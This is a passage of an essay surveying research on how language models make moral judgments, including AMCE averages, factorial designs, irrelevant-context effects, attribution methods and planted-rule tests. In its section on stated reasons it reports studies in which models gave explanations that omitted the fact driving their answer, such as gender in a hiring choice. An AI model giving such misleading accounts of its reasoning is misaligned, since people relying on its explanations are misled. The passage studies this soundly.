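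In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) gave the same dilemmas to 52 language models, all now old, using 5,000 to 50,000 scenarios per model. The GPT-4 models had AMCEs above 0.9 both for sparing humans over pets and for sparing larger groups over smaller ones, compared with about 0.6 for people. Claude 3 Opus saved passengers more often than pedestrians (−0.4), while people saved pedestrians slightly more often (0.1).

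Both AMCEs can exceed 0.9 only if the preferences for sparing humans and for sparing the larger group rarely conflict in the scenarios. If every scenario varied both attributes independently, the larger group would consist of pets in half of them. A model can't spare both the humans and the larger group in those scenarios, so the two AMCEs could add up to at most 1. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of whether GPT-4 would spare one person or five dogs.

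An AMCE also depends on how often the other attributes occur. The table below shows the average effect of one fact when the other is present in 10%, 50% or 90% of cases. For the missed lift, it shows the effect of the promise, and the other rows use the test models from the discussion of Shapley values.

| Model | Other fact in 10% of cases | In 50% | In 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed lift (promise) | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
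| Both needed | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Either suffices | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Exactly one | 0.72 | 0 | −0.72 |

Conjoint experiments often give each attribute an even chance of appearing, which is the worst mix for distinguishing these rules because the averages in the 50% column equal the Shapley values and hide the same differences. When one kind of case is more common than the other, the three rules produce different averages. Running the same experiment with two different mixes is therefore an easy test for interaction, because an effect that does not interact with the other fact stays the same. Reporting the effect separately for cases with and without the other fact, as epidemiologists do for effect modification, is even easier because the data already contain both.

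Later work still tends to rely on the averages. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models 10,000 scenarios that vary nine attributes, then measures how far each model's nine AMCEs are from the human ones. Even if that distance were zero, the model and the people could disagree about half of the combinations, as a "both needed" judge and an "either suffices" judge would if all combinations were equally common.

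*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied AMCEs to a richer set of moral factors. The researchers took 62 moral dilemmas from four psychology papers, labelled each by five factors, including whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it required physical force and whether it was avoidable, and collected 25 human answers per dilemma. Newer models, up to GPT-4, agreed with people more often overall but weighted the factors quite differently from people. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) describes a related mismatch, in which models make judgments similar to people's but view people's motives differently.

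Five factors with two values each have 32 combinations, so 62 stories provide at best about two per combination, too few to measure interactions between factors well. At least one interaction is likely to matter, because a replication in 45 countries found that people condemn a harm especially strongly if it is both intended as a means and inflicted by direct physical force. A table of average effects would divide that extra condemnation between the two factors.

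### Testing every combination

The replication appears in the background to *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, in which Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did test combinations. They combined the race, gender and occupation of the people on the tracks with the number at risk to make 2,048 versions of a trolley problem. They presented each version as a short text, a picture, and the model's own description of the picture. The six models, none of them close to today's best, were LLaVA-v1.6-34B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B, Llama-3.2-90B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

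To measure interactions, the team trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees) to predict each model's decisions. They then used a version of the Shapley value to split the forest's predictions into effects of single attributes and of pairs. For Qwen3-VL-8B, switching from descriptions to pictures reduced the number of people's share of the total effect from about 22% to less than 5%, and raised the share of the characters' attributes from 58% to 95%. In the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, interactions between the attributes of different characters roughly doubled in strength. Yang and colleagues conclude that models respond to whole combinations of visible features when they judge from pictures.

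That conclusion needs some caution. The shares always add up to 100%, so an attribute can gain share just because the others matter less. In a separate test that varied one attribute at a time, the models' preferences between kinds of characters nearly vanished when the test used pictures. Reading errors may also have contributed. When the models copied out the text embedded in the trolley pictures, GPT-4o-mini's copies matched the original by only 67% and Llama's by 84%, partly because of refusals. The scores also describe the random forest, which may have learned patterns that the models don't follow. Since the set contains every combination, one could calculate the interactions directly from the models' decisions.

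The same study gives clearer evidence that the form of a dilemma can change the effect of a moral consideration. When the dilemma was in text, Llama-3.2-90B's log-odds of acting fell by 0.42 if the harm was a means to saving others. With a picture, the same condition raised them slightly, by 0.06.

Some factorial tests show no interaction. Cho and colleagues crossed three levels of morality with four levels of grammatical error. In Mistral Small 4 and Mistral Medium 3.1, the morality of a sentence affected its grammar rating, but they found no significant evidence that this effect depended on the number of errors. The results for morality and price were similar. These tests used only 68 items across 12 combinations, so they could easily have missed a modest interaction.

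Cost is rarely a good reason to avoid such designs. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which compares quick answers with extended reasoning in five frontier models, reports that its 3,000 model calls cost about $30 and took about an hour. At that rate, running all 1,024 versions of a story with ten considerations once would cost around $10. Writing 1,024 coherent versions is harder than paying to run them.

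### Adding context to a dilemma

Sauter and Schirmer, whose vivid descriptions of suffering made models more willing to break moral rules, tried two other changes. Their dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, starts from 302 dilemmas in which one option, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages, breaks a rule. One change spells out the good consequences of breaking the rule, such as preventing further crimes by the gang. The other replaces the strangers with people close to the decision-maker, so the hostages become "your family". The 22 models ranged from Llama-2-7B to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each answered every version 60 times, mostly with extended reasoning switched off.

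Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, models responded most to consequences and least to relationships. The 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas showed the opposite order, shifting by 12 points for relationships, 11 for suffering and 8 for consequences. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the changes as people did. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed with people on only 35% of the originals, but the effect of suffering on its answers correlated with the effect on people's answers across dilemmas (a correlation of 0.61).

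Sauter and Schirmer note that their average shift is an average marginal component effect (AMCE). They made only one change at a time, so each average measures the effect of changing the original dilemma, not the effect of combining changes. For example, good consequences might matter less once the hostages are your family, because the model is already willing to act. The team wrote all three changes for 108 of the dilemmas, so combining them would provide the eight versions needed to test this.

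They also report that the size of the shift, measured in probability, did not depend on how often a model broke rules to begin with. A model that goes from 0.10 to 0.20 and one that goes from 0.40 to 0.50 both move by 10 percentage points, but the first moves about twice as far in log-odds (0.81 against 0.41). On that scale, the more rule-abiding models would seem to be more sensitive.

### Irrelevant passages and stated values

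Consequences and relationships plausibly bear on what one should do, but Shaw and colleagues placed passages before their cases that were meant to be morally irrelevant. Their experiment therefore tests whether irrelevant text influences a model's moral judgments. They used GPT-4.1 and three small open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The largest effects appeared in 500 everyday situations that the models rated as good, acceptable or wrong. The table gives the average probability of "It's wrong".

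| Model | No passage | Neutral passage | Unpleasant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 51% | 47% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44% | 52% | 75% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56% | 43% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 61% | 87% |

GPT-4.1 was the steadiest model in most of the other tests, but here it moved by 32 points, slightly more than Llama and clearly more than Qwen.

An irrelevant passage can also hide the effects of relevant facts. When the prompt began with a passage about something unpleasant, Gemma answered "wrong" in almost every case. Facts about the situation can then do little to change the probability of that answer, so attribution scores based on probability would be near zero for every consideration. The considerations might still have measurable effects on the log-odds.

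In clear-cut moral choices, unpleasant passages only slightly lowered GPT-4.1's average probability of choosing the right action, from 100% to 98.6%. This average could reflect a slight shift in all 687 cases or a complete reversal in about ten, and the second would be much more worrying. Larger models were not reliably less affected. Unpleasant passages lowered the probability of the right action by 11 points in Gemma-3-27B but by only 2 in the smaller Gemma-3-4B. Neither telling models to ignore irrelevant context nor letting Qwen3-4B reason first consistently reduced the effect.

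Qwen's written reasoning suggests one explanation, which is that the model may have interpreted the question "Which of the following would you do?" partly as a request to predict behaviour. In one case it wrote that an earlier experience with a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, and so might affect the decision. A bad mood is relevant to predicting what a person will do even if it is irrelevant to what they ought to do.

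Shaw and colleagues also asked the models to give verdicts on 250 personal dilemmas from Reddit and then explain them. The passages shifted the probabilities of particular verdicts by up to 28 points on average, ignoring direction. A separate classifier scored each explanation for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and these scores typically changed by less than 2 points. The 48-point shift in Gemma is not comparable with these score changes, because it came from the everyday situations, where the models gave no reasons. Net changes on the Reddit dilemmas provide a fairer comparison. After unpleasant passages, Qwen's average probability that the person telling the story was not to blame rose from 44% to 62%, while the values it mentioned stayed much the same.

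That looks like evidence that the explanations left out something that affected the verdict, but five broad values are a coarse measure, and each can support either side. An explanation can cite fairness to blame the storyteller or to excuse them, and the classifier would give it a high fairness score either way.

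## Checking an attribution against a known answer

In the missed-lift example, anyone can check an attribution score because the four probabilities are given. Researchers have tried three kinds of check for real models and long stories. They plant a known rule in a model and see whether a method recovers it, use the scores to predict new verdicts, or compare the scores with those of other methods and with the model's stated reasons.

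### Planting a known rule

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 invented clients. Each client chose between options of one kind, such as flats, which differed in five attributes. They gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, and the client always preferred the option with the higher weighted sum. The training data included 50 choices per client but not the weights.

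The researchers had the models make 50 new choices per client and fitted a logistic regression to estimate the weights they had learned. The estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The correlations may fall short of 1 because the models learned the rule imperfectly or because the regression measured their weights imperfectly.

The models could also partly report their weights. Their reports correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 and 0.50, while reports from the same models without training on the choices were almost unrelated to those weights. Training on correct reports for other clients raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect, since training on the choices may also have taught them to state matching weights.

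This planted rule was purely additive. Both the regression and the reports allowed only one number per attribute, so neither could have shown that a model gave weight to quiet only in small flats. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about considerations that interact.

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand to follow known rules, several of them non-additive. In one, a yes-or-no feature changes the weight of a numerical feature, as when salary counts differently towards a credit score for younger and older clients. In another, one feature cancels the effect of another. Their example is a medical system that treats a normal temperature as a good sign unless the patient has just taken a fever-lowering drug, which Dancy would call a disabler.

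They built the networks by hand because a trained network may fit the data without following the intended rule. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) addresses this by running each test twice, once on the true formula and once on models fitted to noisy data from it. Any error on the true formula comes from the explanation method, while an error on a fitted model may also come from the model, which can learn interactions that the formula does not contain.

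A correct Shapley value can fail to show how the facts combine, so knowing the rule is not enough to judge a score. Planted rules are more useful for testing whether a method identifies which facts belong to the rule and how they combine.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) ran such a test on small language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. The models read routine clinical notes and an instruction to classify the patient as needing immediate care if the note contained a code word such as "saffron". Some instructions required two code words, and others accepted any one of two or three. Without the instruction, the models gave "immediate" a probability below 0.02.

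Delaunay first checked whether the models followed the rule. The smallest did in at most 7% of cases, while those with at least 3 billion parameters did in 85% to 96%. Delaunay then tested whether attribution methods could identify the code words in cases where the model had followed the rule. One method, LIME, fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs on altered versions of the text and counts versions closer to the original more heavily. The table shows precision, the share of top-scoring words that belonged to the rule.

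| Rule | Removing one word at a time | LIME | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Both of two | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Either of two | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Any of three | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97–0.99 |

Removing one word at a time works poorly when any single code word is enough, as in the "either suffices" model. Shapley values identified the code words under every rule but did not show how the rule combined them.

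To tell whether a rule required both words or either one, Delaunay ran all 32 combinations of the five highest-scoring words and looked at the sign of each pair's interaction. A positive sign indicates that both words are needed, and a negative sign that either is enough. Measured in probability, this method identified all the "both" rules and 88% of the "either" rules. Measured in log-odds, it identified 91% and 98%, respectively. Under an "either" rule, most of the probabilities are close to 1, where differences are hard to see without log-odds. Under a "both" rule, most are close to 0, where log-odds exaggerate small errors.

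A smaller test used only four inputs: neither code word, each word alone, and both together, with no other text. The interaction contrast had the correct sign in 98% to 100% of cases. The test works well on clear "both" and "either" rules, but when a verdict falls between them, as in the missed lift, its label can depend on the scale.

None of Delaunay's rules was an "exactly one" rule. Under such a rule, both facts can have Shapley values of zero, so the list of five candidates might include neither. Code words are also easier to find than promises, which people can express in many ways, and a model may not combine moral considerations the way it follows an explicit instruction. A closer test would train a model on moral stories in which "wrong" requires both a promise and a stranding. Researchers would vary the wording and confirm on unseen stories that the model had learned the rule before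 trying any attribution method. This test would extend Zhang and colleagues' simulated additive judge to a language model with a non-additive rule.

### Forecasting new verdicts

If an attribution describes how a model uses considerations, it should help people predict the model's verdicts. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) scored explanations on this basis in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They added up the effects an explanation assigned to each feature and used R² to measure how well the sums reproduced the model's outputs on new data. They did not train a second model to make the predictions, because it might have found patterns missing from the explanation.

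In tests on deliberately damaged explanations, two quality measures that reward explanations for concentrating on a few features gave the damaged versions better scores than the intact ones. A short list of moral considerations may likewise be appealing because it names only a few, but that is not evidence that it is correct.

When considerations occur together, predicting more data of the same kind is a weak test of an attribution. In the found stories about missed lifts, the average probability of "wrong" was 0.42 with a promise and 0.056 without one. Predicting each story's probability from those two averages alone would explain 68% of the variance. If all four combinations of promise and stranding were equally common, the same predictions would explain only 1%, because the difference between the averages includes effects of the stranding. An attribution should therefore be tested on combinations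 that were rare or absent in the data used to produce it.

R² can be high even when an additive description leaves out a large interaction, as the best additive description of the missed lift does. Cases where the possible rules give different decisions are more informative. Delaunay asked four models to forecast another model's decisions on 55 notes, 30 of which contained only some of the code words. The forecasters saw the notes and an explanation, but not the planted rule.

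The strongest forecaster, Gemma4-31B, was right 80% of the time both without an explanation and with single-word Shapley values. Adding the signs of the pairwise interactions raised this to 98%. On notes with only one word of a two-word rule, its score rose from 0 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. A second forecaster improved from 80% to 96%, while the other two improved little or not at all. The test was small, and the signs nearly state the rule, but they supplied information missing from the single-word scores. The difference between forecasters also shows that a forecasting test partly measures how well the forecaster understands the explanation.

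### When direct testing is enough

If checking an attribution requires running the model on new combinations of considerations, one option is to run it on every combination, which is called a *full factorial design*. Five considerations, each present or absent, give 2⁵ = 32 versions of a case, and writing each version in 20 wordings gives 640 prompts. At about one cent per call, the rate in the earlier comparison of quick and extended reasoning, these would cost about $6. Asking each question with the answers in both orders would double the cost.

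Each prompt contributes to many comparisons. For each of the 20 wordings, 16 pairs of versions differ only in the promise, which gives 320 direct measurements of the promise's effect. Each wording also has eight sets of four versions that measure the interaction between the promise and the stranding, which gives 160 measurements. The measurements are not independent, because they share wordings, but differences between wordings show how much an effect depends on phrasing.

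Researchers can use the 32 average verdicts to calculate Shapley values, the effect of removing any consideration, and the interaction among any group of considerations, with any of the 32 versions as the baseline. An attribution would only summarise a table that is already short enough to publish. Direct testing therefore makes attribution unnecessary if researchers have a short list of considerations to test and can edit each one separately.

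The design soon becomes too large, however.

| Considerations | Versions | Prompts with 20 wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 640 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20,480 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20,971,520 |

At one cent per prompt, the last row would cost about $210,000, and nobody could check that all those stories made sense. A cheaper design for 20 considerations tests the story with none of them, with each one alone and with each of the 190 pairs. This takes 211 versions, or 4,220 prompts in 20 wordings. It measures the effect of each consideration and the interaction within each pair when no other considerations are present. To predict the verdict when all 20 are present, we have to assume that larger groups have no further interactions, and there are 1,140 groups of three alone. Sparse methods such as SPEX rely on a similar assumption. Small errors in the 190 pair terms could also add up and make the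 prediction less accurate.

Attribution is most useful for choosing what to test. If a long chat log might contain dozens of relevant facts, a researcher could score its sentences and vary the five highest-scoring facts in new stories. They should also vary any fact that moral argument suggests is important, since the scores can miss an "exactly one" pattern. Bilodeau and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their impossibility theorems.

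### When methods disagree, and when they agree

In practice, people often check an attribution by trying another method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods, and 21 had seen them disagree. One recalled two explanations of a refused loan. A past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other.

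One study compared six methods, including LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients. On a small network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave fewer than 10% of the top 11 words the same rank. In a follow-up survey about which of two conflicting explanations to trust, 86% of responses were based on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or were admissions of not knowing.

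The network is now outdated, but later studies have found similar disagreements. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used LIME and integrated gradients to rank the same explanations for 10,880 questions, and the two methods ranked the same explanation first only about 20% of the time. Training a language model to score better under one method improved its scores under the other only a little. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, LIME and Shapley values shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh by Shapley value.

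Sarpong and Commey point out that methods that disagree in this way may be measuring different things. In the missed lift example, the promise's scores of 0.08, 0.19 and 0.30 differ for this reason, and all three are correct. Different scores are evidence of a mistake only if the methods are supposed to calculate the same quantity, with the same baseline and scale.

Agreement between attribution methods proves little if the methods share a limitation. For example, neither Shapley values nor integrated gradients can distinguish the "both needed" model from the "either suffices" model, so using one to confirm the other would not help.

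Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared how well attribution methods agree with each other and with measured effects. They trained a small neural network to classify film reviews as positive or negative from 116 internal features of GPT-2 Small. The feature rankings from Shapley values, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. They then changed each feature inside GPT-2 and measured the shift in its preference between "wonderful" and "awful". The best scores correlated at only 0.28 with the size of the shift, and none reliably predicted its direction.

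Part of the gap may come from the set-up, since the methods explained the small network while the interventions changed GPT-2's output. But agreement between the methods did not reveal this mismatch. When the researchers replaced the small network with a linear classifier, the three methods became algebraically equivalent and had to give identical scores, so their agreement was uninformative.

They also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. The attribution scores ranked an affected feature above an unaffected one 79% of the time when they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, but 52% of the time, close to chance, when they deleted a sentence's only emotive word. This could matter for moral omissions. If a model condemns the driver partly because he did not apologise, the story may contain no word for a method to score, and it would be safer to add an apology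 and see whether the verdict changes.

### Comparing scores with stated reasons

An attribution can also be compared with the model's own explanation of its verdict. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measured how well such explanations matched the facts that influenced the answer. They had GPT-4o list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept removed or changed. After running each version 50 times, they compared each concept's effect on the answers with how often the explanations cited it.

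In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, who was now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

Another question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that it could not tell, and its explanations never mentioned wealth. When the question no longer said who was rich, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. The men's wealth affected its answers about 20 times as much as the tasks they were doing, but its explanations always cited the tasks.

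Across 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, the correlation between how much a fact affected the answer and how often explanations cited it was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions, the correlations were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. These estimates are too uncertain to rank the models, which are all old, but they show that explanations can sound reasonable yet omit an influential fact.

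Changing one concept at a time can also make an accurate explanation look wrong. In an "either suffices" case, changing either fact alone leaves the model's answer the same, so an explanation that correctly cited both facts would seem to cite two irrelevant ones. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several concepts at once.

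A match between stated reasons and measured effects can also be a coincidence. On the bias questions, the GPT models' explanations consistently cited what the people were doing, whether or not it affected the answer. When it did affect the answer, the explanation was right, but the model would probably have given it anyway. The results of Plunkett and colleagues are stronger evidence that models can report what influences them, because their random weights made it hard to succeed by giving generally plausible reasons.

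Agreement with people's verdicts is weaker evidence still. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* asked five models and two groups of people to judge a physician who discovered fraudulent billing. The physician either stayed silent or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Each model's average ratings of the physician's character in the four cases correlated with the first group's at 0.90 to 0.95. But four averages are a weak basis for comparison. Llama-3.1-8B correlated at 0.92 even though it rated the physician who stayed silent and the one who went to the newspaper almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08 out of 6.

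People and the models differed much more in how they rated motives. People thought a physician who reported the fraud was no more motivated by a wish to help others than one who stayed silent. The models rated this motive 0.65 to 3.52 points higher when the physician reported the fraud. People also rated hostility towards colleagues 0.66 points higher when the physician reported the fraud, while the models' changes ranged from −0.38 to +0.49. When people saw hostile motives, they tended to rate the physician's character lower, and this link was weaker in four of the five models.

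This doesn't show that the models ignored hostility when they judged character. Each model rated motives and character in the same response, so the two ratings could be linked without either affecting the other. A direct test would be to state the motive in the story. Pairing each of the four actions with a hostile and a neutral motive gives eight versions, and comparing versions with the same action would show how much hostility changes each model's judgment of the physician.
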